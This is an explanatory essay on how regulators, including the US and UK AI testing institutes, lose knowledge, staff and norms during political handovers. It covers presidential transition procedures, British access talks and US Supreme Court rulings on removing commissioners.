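# Preserving a regulator's knowledge and norms when political leadership changes

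## What can a regulator lose when its political leaders change?

A regulator is a public body that makes or enforces rules for an industry. It may license nuclear plants, approve medicines or supervise banks. The work is mostly technical, and cases can run for years. Most of the staff keep their jobs when voters choose a new government, but the leaders often do not. A handover is the period from an election or a change of leader until the new leadership is in place at the agency. It therefore puts newcomers in charge of an organisation with a lot of unfinished work.

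Voters elect governments partly to change what public bodies do, so some disruption is intended. But a change of leadership can also leave an agency less able to do its job, whoever is in charge, because it has lost people, know-how, contacts or habits that nobody decided to get rid of. Scholars of public administration have written about this kind of loss for more than 25 years. It now matters for newer bodies, the government units that test the models of frontier AI developers, which are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The American and British units were both set up in 2023, and both have already come under a new government.

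### Who normally leaves

Political appointees hold the top positions in a regulator. The elected leadership chooses them, and they normally leave with it. Senior career executives work below them and run the budget, the staff and the flow of cases. These executives are career officials, civil servants who are hired on merit and expected to serve successive governments, and they have risen to the top management ranks (in the United States, the Senior Executive Service). The technical staff work under them. These engineers, toxicologists, accountants and inspectors read what firms submit and check on site whether it is true.

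A change of government normally changes only an agency's top layer of staff, at least formally. In the United States, a new president has more than 4,000 appointments to make across the government, about 1,200 of which need Senate confirmation, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Agency Transition Guide* (2023). Career executives provide the continuity. By law, each agency head must choose a senior career official to plan the transition no later than May of an election year. That official's staff then brief the agency review team (the people a president-elect sends to study the agency before inauguration) and later the new appointees. Career executives also get practice with new appointees between elections, because an average of 80% of senior appointees under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama served less than four years.

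A change of leadership affects the lower layers less directly. New leaders can reassign an executive, stop hiring or merge a division, and some experts choose to leave. But people also leave for reasons unrelated to elections. A British policy official told Allott (2025), a journalist writing for *Civil Service World*, that in theory ministers come and go while civil servants stay, but in practice officials have to change posts to get promoted. Any claim that a change of government caused an agency to lose staff therefore has to account for the agency's existing rate of turnover.

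### Four kinds of loss

Suppose an inspector has to judge a safety case, which is an operator's written argument, backed by test results and calculations, that a hazardous plant is safe enough to run. The plant is twenty years old and this is its fifth safety case. The inspector is competent but new to the site, and the colleague who dealt with the fourth left during the last handover.

She first needs the written records: the earlier safety cases, the letters, and above all the note explaining why the regulator once accepted a relief valve below the usual standard. Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, set out four ways such a note can fail to reach her: nobody wrote it, the agency lost it, she cannot get at it quickly, or it is easy to reach but nobody thinks to look. A better archive will help with lost and inaccessible notes, but it does little if nobody wrote the note or thinks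 to look for it.

Pollitt's article describes a regulator that had several of these problems at once: OFTEL, which supervised British telecommunications after privatisation. One would expect precedent to matter a great deal in that work, yet OFTEL did much of its business in meetings and kept poor notes of them. It moved from paper to electronic files without a systematic plan, so parts of the email record went missing. Staff left so often that consultants were sometimes the best available source on its past work.

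The departed colleague also had tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained from practice and not fully written down. He knew that this operator measures corrosion where the pipe is easiest to reach, which forty pages of the safety case to read first, and that a suspiciously smooth test curve usually means somebody has averaged out the bad days' results. None of this was secret, but writing it down had never been anyone's job, and much of it would look odd in a file.

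The regulator can also lose his relationships with people outside it. The plant's chief engineer used to telephone him about small anomalies before the law required the plant to report them. The regulator's lawyers knew from long experience what the local courts accept as proof. An inspector in another country once warned him about the same make of valve. Relationships like these can break even if nobody leaves the regulator, as happened to the UK AI institute (the AI Safety Institute from 2023, the AI Security Institute since February 2025). The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and the institute's testing had resumed by October 2026. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the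 British government said the resumption followed work with the developers and with Washington.

Finally, a regulator can lose its norms, the ways of working that staff are expected to follow without orders. Suppose an inspector finds that a plant's relief valve is inadequate. In a regulator with strong norms, she says so plainly in her report, her manager does not ask her to soften it, and the agency publishes it even though the minister wants the plant open by spring. These norms can disappear even if every file is still in place and every post is filled. The inspector sees how colleagues are treated, learns that such findings are unwelcome, and starts to soften hers.

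### Why records alone do not carry institutional memory

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still recall and use from its past work, through its records or its people. Pollitt defined institutional amnesia as a decline in the ability and willingness of public bodies to draw on past experience that may be relevant. An agency that has complete records but is unwilling to consult them has amnesia by this definition.

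He blamed four trends: constant reorganisation, repeated changes in how offices store their records, the decline of public service as a lifelong career, and management fashions that treat the past as irrelevant. These can all occur without an election, but a handover can bring several together in a few months because new leaders are often under pressure to show that they are doing something new. In 1995, the manager of a British hospital told him with pride that within 18 months she had removed all but one of the service directors she inherited. His evidence is mostly anecdotes like this and other people's case studies, and he acknowledged that nobody had done the research needed to say how widespread the problem was.

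In *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?*, Pollitt (2009) identified four places where an organisation holds its memory: the heads of its staff, its files and databases, its management system, and the norms and values of its culture. Of these, only the files and databases are an archive. He did not include inspectors' outside contacts, but later research gives reason to add them.

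Even a diligent agency may not be able to preserve everything it knows in writing. One reason is that staff may not read the records. When Pollitt asked a senior European Commission official why her colleagues made so little use of past evaluations, she answered: "The problem with the Commission is a problem of institutional memory." The archives were full, but staff had no time to consult them, ambitious officials moved every three years or so, and some did not know that the documents existed. Officials may also leave things out. Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, told Allott that freedom-of-information requests and public inquiries have made officials nervous, and that she doubts they will be as frank as possible in writing. So the colleague's note may leave out the true reason for accepting the relief valve.

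An inspector needs both a written record and someone who can explain what it was for. *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (Corbett, Grube and colleagues, 2017) contrasts a "static" view of memory, in which a department holds one authoritative account on file, with a "dynamic" one, in which people inside and outside government keep the past usable by retelling and reinterpreting it. The paper draws on 40 interviews about four policies in three countries. Documents still matter in its account, and an auditor-general's report on the introduction of smart electricity meters in the Australian state of Victoria became a fixed part of officials' story about what went wrong. The static view deserves more weight for a regulator than the paper gives it, because a firm that appeals against a decision is entitled to reasons and to some consistency with earlier cases, and a story that changes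 with each telling is a poor basis for either.

Records can survive a change of government and still be of almost no use without someone who knows the work, as in a case that Allott describes. In 2011 Britain's new coalition government disbanded a cross-government team of policy experts at the Department of Health as part of its spending cuts. One member, Kathy Melling, spent her last weeks archiving everything. The work was still officially a priority and a smaller team was to continue it, but there was no formal handover. Within weeks the new officials were emailing Melling at the private address she had left. They knew almost nothing about the subject, could not find the digital archive, and appeared to be starting the work again from scratch. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns a policy team rather than a regulator.

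In *Institutional amnesia and public policy*, Stark and Head drew on interviews with 100 senior practitioners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and found that they widely regarded amnesia as a serious problem. ANZSOG's *Why government agencies forget* (2019) summarises a related article by Stark that also rests on 100 interviews in those four countries, so the two studies are probably not independent evidence. In that article, Stark looked at what governments retained from four inquiries into disasters, including the 2009 bushfires in Victoria and the SARS outbreak in Ontario. Memory was weakest in the central departments close to the prime minister, where fast-rising officials pass through quickly. Ordinary departments did somewhat better, partly because outside interest groups preserved the lessons by repeating the same message. Expert agencies did best, because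 their specialists stay to deepen their knowledge and regard keeping the lessons alive as part of the job.

Most regulators are more like the expert agency than the prime minister's office, which is mildly reassuring. But the expert agency's advantage comes from specialists who stay, so a regulator loses it if a handover drives them out. The interviews record what practitioners believe about forgetting after disasters and do not measure how a change of government affects a regulator.

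Some forgetting is healthy. Stark argues in *Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2024) that too much remembering can stop an agency from retrying something that once failed, and Corbett and colleagues point out that a long memory can give officials an advantage over the politicians they serve. A regulator loses something when a new head makes a decision without being able to find out why the old rule was there. If the new head reads the note about the relief valve, understands it and decides to apply the stricter standard, the regulator has lost nothing.

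### How to tell whether a regulator has survived

Three tests help to judge what a regulator has lost: whether the people stay, whether the practices continue, and whether the decisions and publications keep their quality. A regulator can pass one test and fail another, although experienced people usually sustain good practices and good practices usually produce good decisions. For example, every inspector may stay while a new chief sends all reports to the minister's office before publication. Or half the inspectors may leave while the procedures manual stays in force, and the reviewers may still review every safety case by the deadline but no longer notice where the operator measured the corrosion.

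The tests also differ in how reliable their early results are. Staff numbers are available early, but they don't change when a graduate replaces a twenty-year veteran. Anyone who follows the agency's routine output can observe its practices. Quality takes longest to judge, because a plant with a bad valve may run for ten years without an accident. It is also the easiest to confuse with politics, since a new government may lawfully weigh cost against risk differently. A decision whose stated reasons no longer address the evidence is a better sign of decline than a changed decision.

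The US AI centre has kept some of its practices and lost others. This Commerce Department unit was called the AI Safety Institute in 2023, became CAISI in June 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Staff have left, it has no permanent leader and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). It still has a role in the administration's arrangements for testing frontier models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026). Because the centre no longer publishes its research, outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the testing is as good as it was.

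### Regulators and evaluators

The inspector in the example can compel the operator to comply, because her agency can stop the plant if the operator withholds the safety case or submits a bad one. A body that lacks such powers and tests only what a company agrees to show it is an evaluator. The American and British AI bodies are mainly evaluators.

The US Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using that framework to require licences or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced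 in November 2026 would make reviews compulsory, but give the access to the National Security Agency.

A House of Commons committee concluded in 2026 that the British institute also depends on voluntary cooperation, and called for a separate regulator with legal power to pause risky training and to delay or prohibit deployment, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reported. New York State's new testing centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, but from January 2027 a state law, the RAISE Act, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

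A handover can threaten an evaluator's access more than a regulator's. A regulator that loses half its experts and most of its goodwill still has its statute, so firms must keep sending it their safety cases, and new staff can learn to assess them. An evaluator's access depends on developers who think cooperation is worthwhile, and sometimes on a foreign government that permits it. If those relationships lapse, the evaluator may have no models to test even if it keeps all its staff.

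## How does an incoming government review a regulator?

An incoming American president has roughly 75 days between the election and the inauguration to learn what more than 100 federal agencies are doing and to choose people to run them. The Presidential Transition Act of 1963 governs the transition. Before Congress passed it, outgoing and incoming presidents improvised each handover, and the incoming president's party paid most of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). The Act provides public money, offices and equipment through the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing.

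Until the handover of 2008–09, most of this help came after the election. Congress has since amended the Act several times to start the work earlier. Since 2010, GSA has had to offer the main candidates offices and services by about the start of September. The 2015 amendment created a council of agency transition directors, the career officials who plan each agency's handover, and gave agencies until 1 November to finish their briefing materials. The 2019 amendment requires each agency to decide by 15 September which career official will temporarily fill each senior political post. Under the 2022 amendment, if two or more candidates have not conceded five days after the election, GSA supports all of them until the outcome is clear enough to single one out.

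The Act has two gaps that matter to a regulator. It does not apply when a president replaces an agency's head mid-term, which happens far more often than a change of president. Its rules on disclosing donors and team members bind a transition team only if the team accepts GSA's services, so a team that can fund itself can avoid them.

### What each side prepares before the election

Inside the agency, the transition director usually starts from the papers of the previous handover. According to the Partnership for Public Service, the Environmental Protection Agency's team in 2020 restored the document site from the 2016 handover with help from the person who had managed it, then asked executives which papers to keep, update or drop. A handover can strengthen an agency's memory a little, because every four years the staff have to write down what they do and why.

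Before the election, the candidate's team cannot enter the agencies, so it works from public documents. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Presidential Transition Guide* (2023), Barack Obama's team in 2008 wrote a two-page summary and a 20-page paper on each agency's main issues, along with a list of outsiders to consult and a file of background data. Volunteers also compiled "promise books", which listed every commitment the candidate had made in a policy area and where he had made it. These books shape what the reviewers later look for. If a candidate has promised faster approval of industrial plants, the team will ask a safety regulator how long each approval takes, but probably not why the regulator once accepted a relief valve below the usual standard.

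Agency review teams vary in size. George W. Bush's teams in 2000 had three to six people for each agency, while Joe Biden's in 2020 had more than 500 people for 38 agencies. Most members are volunteers, drawn from the campaign, universities, the private sector and earlier administrations. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of regulation on the Biden team that reviewed the White House budget office, had previously worked there as an analyst and attorney, according to a transcript from the Harvard Kennedy School (2021). Obama's teams avoided recruiting congressional staff, partly to limit leaks, and Mitt Romney's 2012 team barred registered lobbyists from entering the agencies on its behalf.

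### The agreements that open the door

The president-elect's transition team may not enter an agency until it and the White House have signed a memorandum on the terms of access. The Act sets 1 October as the target date for signing. For example, Donald Trump's chief of staff and the chair of Biden's transition team signed the 2020 agreement on 30 September. Under that agreement, the team had to send the White House a written list of who would visit each agency, and confirm that each person had made the required disclosures and had no conflict of interest. The White House had to name a contact at each agency to receive the team's requests.

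The agreement adds steps for non-public information. The agency must brief the visitor on confidentiality, label the documents and record what it disclosed. The visitor must sign a statement that he or she knows of no personal financial interest that the matter would directly affect. The agency may also forbid the visitor to take papers out of the building. These steps matter at a regulator because the outsiders who understand an industry best often earn their living in it.

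Transition teams normally sign two other agreements. One, with GSA, covers services such as secure email. The other, with the Department of Justice, lets the FBI start the background checks that team members without a security clearance need before they can see classified material.

### Briefing books

The law requires agencies to prepare briefing materials but doesn't specify their contents. The Partnership for Public Service recommends two versions. The first is a short binder for the review team, with an organisation chart, the budget, pending decisions and the deadlines in the first 30, 60 and 90 days. The second is a longer "owner's manual" for the new appointees to receive later, which adds the agency's history, litigation, enforcement process and audit findings.

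Briefing materials are of limited use to new leaders unless somebody explains why the facts matter. In 2020 the Department of Justice had career officials write up the history of problems they would soon face. The Environmental Protection Agency uses a two-page form for each issue, which covers the scale of the problem, the legal obligations, recent action, sensitivities, the outside groups likely to complain and the options. Offices that fill in a form together need not agree on the options, so a new administrator can see when staff are divided.

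These books are unlikely to contain the staff's frankest views, because many of the readers are not federal employees and members of the public can sometimes obtain the papers under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies therefore do much of the explaining aloud. In 2016 the FBI kept its papers short so that readers would ask for a meeting, and in 2020 the Treasury held over 100 virtual briefings. This is sensible, but the next transition director inherits the cautious papers without the spoken explanations.

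Some agencies also tailor their material to the winner. In 2016 the health department's transition team tracked both candidates' positions, then gave the Trump team ten priorities that reflected his promises. The Partnership for Public Service reports that this helped build a close working relationship. A regulator has to be more careful, because staff who select what the new leaders will want to hear may leave out the finding those leaders most need.

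### What the teams ask, and what they miss

After the election, the teams' main tasks are to identify the decisions due in the first 100 to 200 days, find quick successes and hidden problems, and gather material for nominees' Senate hearings. The Obama transition told its teams to interview political leaders, career managers, and budget and personnel officers at the largest agencies. The teams collected information and had no authority to make decisions. They were told not even to appear to approve or disapprove of anything the agency was deciding.

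If such a team visited the safety regulator from the earlier example, it would have four or five weeks and would mostly meet managers. The inspector who knows where the operator measures corrosion would not be on the interview list, and her manager may not know that she knows it. Even if the team did meet her, people use this kind of knowledge on real cases and struggle to recite it on request. Teams that include former staff do better, because former staff know which questions to ask. Before the 2020 election, Biden's teams spent thousands of hours interviewing former agency officials and experts, which probably brought them closer to the agencies' tacit knowledge than any briefing binder could.

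Norms are even harder to observe. The career staff are using the same meetings to judge the new administration, and they have good reason to be on their best behaviour. The Partnership's template for new appointees includes an overview of the agency's culture and the results of the annual staff survey. The survey can reveal low morale, but it would not show whether inspectors feel free to publish a finding that the minister dislikes. The team would have to compare several years of draft reports with the published versions to learn that, and it does not have the time.

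An incoming government's review team mostly cannot see confidential information about companies. The Obama team's rules barred members from requesting or accepting personnel files, privileged legal advice, or non-public information about enforcement actions, lawsuits and adjudications. The 2020 agreement also recognized that the law would prevent agencies from sharing some material. The team can therefore learn that the regulator has an enforcement case against a plant's operator, but not how strong the evidence is. These limits make sense because team members are private citizens, and some will return to private employers. But pending cases and company data make up much of a regulator's work, so its new head may start out knowing less about this work, the most sensitive part of the job, than about anything else.

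### From reports to nominations and first-day orders

In 2008, Obama's teams at the largest agencies had to submit a draft strategy paper by 26 November, a budget memo by 1 December and final papers by 8 December. A "user's manual" with details of staff, money, law and pending rules followed on 12 December. The team limited the strategy paper to 25 pages because it thought nobody would read anything longer. Earlier agency leaders had complained that such reports were too long and unwieldy to be much help.

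The reports then go to the personnel team, the nominees, and the policy and legal staff. The personnel team learns which posts are hardest to leave empty, which appointees might stay for a while and which career officials stand out. On 19 January 2017, for instance, the Trump team announced that it had asked 50 Obama officials to remain temporarily. Nominees use the reports to prepare for their hearings, and in 2020 the review teams briefed eight high-level nominees, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *The Purpose and Process of Agency Review* (2024). The policy and legal staff use the reports to draft the first executive orders.

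A review affects a regulator most directly when the new government uses it to halt rules. Romney's plan for the Department of Justice, which he never carried out, asked the review team to list every rule in preparation, every finished rule not yet published and every published rule not yet in force, along with their costs, benefits and legal deadlines. Within hours of taking office, a new president with such a list can order a halt to the rules he opposes. But the list may not record why the staff thought a rule was needed, and the order may arrive before anyone has explained the reason to the regulator's new head.

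Many review team members join the new administration, and the Partnership describes the review as an unstated way of training future appointees. But team members often join a different agency from the one they studied, so the regulator's new head may have the 25-page review without its writer on staff.

### Why a commission gets a different review

Several members run a multi-member commission together, and they usually serve fixed terms that do not end with the presidency. A department's political leaders normally resign at a change of president, so its review team is preparing for an almost complete change at the top. At a commission, most of the decision-makers may still be there the next morning. (How far a president may remove them is a question for the next section.)

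The Obama team therefore told reviewers to take particular care with independent agencies, to avoid seeming to intrude on their independence. The main purpose of such a review was to tell the president-elect and his personnel staff what was pending, so that they could make informed appointments. In some cases there is no review. The Memory Hole 2, a one-person archive of government records, asked agencies for their transition briefings. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission replied that all its commissioners were serving active terms, that no team had scheduled a visit and that it had prepared nothing. The archive also lists the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission among the agencies that either found no such records or said they did not have to create any.

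A light review protects a commission's independence and may do little harm while experienced members remain. But if several members are replaced within a year, the new ones may have no briefing book. The political case for a light review has also weakened. In April 2023 Trump promised to bring the independent regulators under presidential authority (Camacho, 2024, *Trump wants agencies on a short leash*). On 18 February 2025 he ordered them to submit their rules for White House review and to coordinate their policies and priorities with his office (Jenner & Block, *Recent Executive Actions on Agency Independence*). A future team that starts from this order would have reason to review a commission much as it reviews a department.

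### Four American handovers

| Election | When the teams reached agencies | What determined the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2008 | Soon after the election | The outgoing and incoming teams cooperated |
| 8 November 2016 | Mostly around Thanksgiving (24 November) | Trump changed his transition leadership after the election |
| 3 November 2020 | From 23 November | GSA took three weeks to recognise Biden as the apparent winner |
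| 5 November 2024 | From mid-December | Trump's team signed the White House agreement on 26 November |

Practitioners hold up the 2008 handover as a model. The Bush and Obama liaisons spoke twice a day for the first few weeks and settled disputes over access as they arose. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, agreed to stay under the new president and told his officials to cooperate fully. This example is less useful for a regulator than it might seem, because Defence was an unusual case. It was at war, and Gates had every reason to want a good handover since he would still be running the department afterwards.

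Trump's pre-election operation in 2016 had 39 agency review teams and several hundred volunteers, but much of their preparation was lost. He changed the leadership of the transition immediately after winning, which delayed contact with the agencies. Agency staff had finished their briefing books on time but had nobody to brief for weeks. Some agencies didn't hear from the new administration until just before the inauguration or even after it.

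The outgoing side caused the 2020 delay. Trump refused to concede, and GSA withheld the formal recognition that Biden's review teams needed for access to the agencies. The teams still finished their reports at about the usual time in December. They had started early, and many members had already worked in government. Losing three weeks evidently does less damage to an experienced team than to a new one, although nobody can say what the teams would have found with the extra time.

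*The 2024-25 Presidential Transition* (Monti, Blachman and Haddad, 2025) reviews the most recent handover for the Partnership for Public Service. Trump's team signed the agreement with the Department of Justice on 4 December and never signed the one with the General Services Administration, because it did not want to disclose its donors and review team members. As a result, it lost roughly six weeks of work with the agencies. The team also used private servers, so agencies could not send it sensitive material by ordinary email. Officials received requests from several web domains, and some were not legitimate. People not on the approved lists also came asking for access, some as members of the "Department of Government Efficiency", the president-elect's cost-cutting initiative. A regulator that holds companies' trade secrets has to refuse such requests until it can establish who is asking.

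In other respects, the 2024 teams did better than their late start would suggest. Many members had worked in the same agencies during Trump's first term. Career transition directors told Monti and colleagues that these members could renew old working relationships and often asked well-informed follow-up questions. Outside policy groups had also spent years drafting plans and recruiting staff, which let the new administration issue executive orders at a record rate. Monti and colleagues warn that plans written without input from current officials can have blind spots.

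### The British way

Power changes hands much faster in Britain. Keir Starmer became prime minister on 5 July 2024, the day after the general election, and began naming his cabinet within hours. That handover put the UK AI institute under new ministers. Britain has no 75-day transition and no equivalent of the agency review team, so most of the preparation has to happen before the vote.

The review takes place in access talks, a convention that dates from 1964. The prime minister authorises opposition politicians to meet the permanent secretaries, the career officials who head the departments. The meetings are confidential and ministers do not attend. The politicians explain their plans and ask how the departments work. The officials may ask what those plans would involve, but they do not normally give policy advice. The talks focus on departments, so an arm's-length regulator may hear about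 the new government's intentions only through the department that sponsors it.

The permanent secretary stays on after a change of government and briefs the new minister on the first day. By convention, ministers do not normally see the papers of a previous government of another party, so officials are the main source of knowledge about the department's past work. Keeping the permanent secretary spares the department an inspection by outsiders and a long wait for new leaders. But the minister depends heavily on the officials' account, and officials often change posts. According to the Partnership for Public Service, Australian civil servants write two sets of briefs before an election, one for each possible government, and deliver the set that fits the winner.

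Both systems depend on goodwill. A British prime minister can delay the talks. In the United States, an outgoing administration can hold up access, as in 2020, and an incoming team can decline much of the help, as in 2024.

### Does a better review preserve more knowledge?

A review team that arrives early and listens well may learn which experts a regulator cannot do without, and why an odd-looking rule exists, before the new president signs anything. Staff may also be more willing to stay if their first meeting with the new leadership goes well.

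The evidence for this is practitioners' testimony. The Partnership's guides draw on interviews with people who ran transitions, and Monti and colleagues relied on participants' reflections and press reports. These people know the process well and can say whether a briefing book was useful or a meeting built trust, but their accounts do not establish whether the agency still had its best engineers two years later. The Partnership also trains and advises transition teams, so it has some interest in concluding that preparation helps.

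A well-informed review team can use what it knows to remove experts as easily as to keep them. In the 2024 handover, the reviewers knew their agencies unusually well, and the career directors valued this. But after 20 January, executive orders on the federal workforce hurt the agencies' work and morale. Within days, political appointees temporarily filling vacant posts as acting officials reassigned senior career executives. The law forbids such involuntary moves for 120 days after a new agency head is appointed, but government guidance does not count naming an acting official as an appointment, so the ban did not automatically apply. Monti and colleagues expect the loss of expertise under this administration to make the 2028 handover harder.

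A good review is more likely to prevent accidental losses than deliberate ones. For example, it can stop a new head from closing a small unit without realising that only its staff can read a certain kind of test result. It will not protect the unit if the new government understands what the unit does and still wants to close it.

Researchers could test the claim using the 2016 handover, when some agencies received a transition team in November and others had no contact until the inauguration. They could compare how many experts each group of agencies lost over the next two years, and whether the agencies' decisions still dealt with the evidence. But transition teams first visit the agencies they most want to change, so the agencies reviewed earliest might lose the most experts even if the reviews helped.

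## Whom may a new government dismiss?

A new American president may dismiss the head of a department on the first day without giving a reason. Since the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he may also dismiss members of most regulatory commissions this way, though Congress had tried to protect them for more than a century. So if an agency review team warns him that a commissioner will resist his plans, he no longer has to wait for that commissioner's term to end. Career officials are much better protected from dismissal, although a 2026 regulation lets the president take that protection away from some of them.

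### How Congress protected commissions

"Independent agency" has a narrow meaning in American law. The law firm Paul, Weiss defines it as an agency whose statute bars the president from removing its principal officers for political reasons. The standard example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Its five commissioners had for-cause protection, which meant the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". They serve seven-year terms that end at different times, so a president who waited for terms to expire would fill about three of the five seats in four years. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, and the Senate has to confirm each commissioner.

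If a commission like this ran the safety regulator from the earlier example, a new president could choose a new chair from among the members, and the chair could change the agenda at once. But the colleagues who had voted to accept the relief valve below the usual standard would still be there to explain why, and those from the other party would have no reason to keep quiet. Legislators wanted this effect when they created the FTC in 1914, and spoke of "a continuous policy" that a change of president would not disturb.

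Some commissions had the same independence through an institutional norm, without the legal protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission have no for-cause clause in their statutes, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter*, but this had rarely made a difference in practice.

### Ninety years of *Humphrey's Executor*

The Constitution describes how officers are appointed, but impeachment is the only way of removing them that it mentions. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president must be able to remove the people who execute the laws on his behalf. The case arose after Woodrow Wilson fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required.

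Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court made an exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" because its work was "quasi-legislative" (investigating for Congress and filling in the details of a statute) and "quasi-judicial" (recommending remedies to the courts).

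Humphrey was a poor example of neutral expertise. Gorsuch describes him as a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. For-cause protection shields officials from dismissal whether or not they know the work.

Within weeks of the ruling, the House amended the bill for a National Labor Relations Board to give its members the same protection. The Court applied the principle to a war claims commission in 1958, and in 1988 to an independent counsel who investigated high officials.

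The Court began narrowing protections against dismissal in 2010, when it struck down an arrangement in which one protected body supervised another. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that the bureau's single director could not be protected from dismissal without cause. The Court said that presidents may generally remove executive officials at will, and treated *Humphrey's Executor* as an exception for expert commissions with several members. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the bureau's structure by turning it into a commission. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the new rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and President Biden replaced that director the same day.

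For the next five years, a new president could dismiss a regulator's single director immediately on taking office, but could not do the same to the members of a commission.

### The argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. He named a Republican chair, and the former chair resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or malfeasance, writing only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same commission and the same clause. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling, took the case before the appeal had finished, and ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026.

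Roberts, writing for the majority, based the Supreme Court's decision on accountability. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President. He cannot execute every law himself, so he needs officers, who use his power. Voters can hold him responsible for what those officers do only if he controls them, and Roberts held that he controls them only if he can dismiss them at will. Otherwise, people harmed by a bad FTC rule cannot tell whom to vote out.

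Roberts found support in a 1789 debate, when the First Congress created the first departments and had to decide who could dismiss the officials who led them. Congress dropped wording that appeared to grant the president this power and adopted wording that assumed he already had it. Roberts took this to mean that Congress cannot restrict the power.

The FTC was then an easy case for the majority. It writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars, and Roberts classed all of this as executing the law. He wrote that nothing was left of *Humphrey's Executor* except the remark that a body with no executive power might fall outside the rule, and the Court overruled anything else that might have remained.

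Roberts also rejected the idea that removal protection produces government by experts. He argued that an agency free of the president is still subject to politics and often just becomes more dependent on Congress. He cited, among other sources, a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and dissented. Slaughter had proposed that courts uphold any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts replied that this would allow Congress to put the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Department of Justice beyond the president's control.

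Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution's text contains no unlimited removal power and that the founding generation did not assume one. While urging the states to ratify the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the Senate would have to consent before a president could "displace" an officer, so a new president would cause less upheaval among officials. The majority answered that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that Hamilton later described removal as part of the executive power. In Sotomayor's reading, the legislators of 1789 debated whether the president could remove officers on his own, and did not settle whether Congress could set conditions. Congresses and more than a dozen presidents had since built protected commissions, beginning with the railway regulator of 1887.

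Sotomayor accepted that officials should answer to the president, but she thought continuity and impartial administration were constitutional values too, and that the Constitution leaves the elected branches to balance them against accountability. Presidents had always had influence over the FTC. They named its chair, shaped its budget and could still dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. Its priorities had shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden.

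Her argument that the safeguards depend on each other matters most for preserving a regulator's knowledge. If a president can fire every commissioner from the other party, the party-balance rule no longer guarantees that the commission has any members from that party. A seven-year term lasts only as long as the president wants it to. The president could even dismiss members until only the chair remained. The FTC is good evidence for this, since it had only two commissioners left on the day of the ruling, both Republicans.

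The justices disagreed mainly about who gets to strike the balance, and the case did not depend on whether for-cause protection makes agencies more competent. Neither side offered systematic evidence on that question, and Sotomayor conceded that nobody on the Court knew whether the change would improve government. *Slaughter* removed an important legal barrier, but the decision is not evidence of how much expertise that barrier had preserved. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy may swing more between administrations. That seems likely, but the staff and their methods can stay in place even when policy changes.

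Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about what would follow. The commissions keep their wide powers to write rules and judge disputes, and the president can now coordinate them. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but an FTC rule could then outlaw one of its trade practices. Congress could take some of the powers back, but a president would probably veto the attempt.

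### Why the Federal Reserve was different

Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve 14-year terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President", and presidents have sometimes reappointed a chair whom the other party chose. No president had fired a governor in the bank's first 111 years. In August 2025, Trump announced that he had removed one, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. She denied the allegations and sued.

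The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on the same day as *Slaughter* but reached the opposite result, by five votes to four. The ruling is interim. A district court had issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept Cook in office while her case continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend it. The justices therefore had to consider whether the government was likely to win, and the majority thought it was not.

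According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that courts may review whether a president had cause to remove a governor, and may keep the governor in office during the review. The president must give the governor notice and a hearing before the removal. The hearing can be entirely in writing, but the governor must be told the evidence and have time to answer it. Cook had not been given this chance, and that was enough to decide the application.

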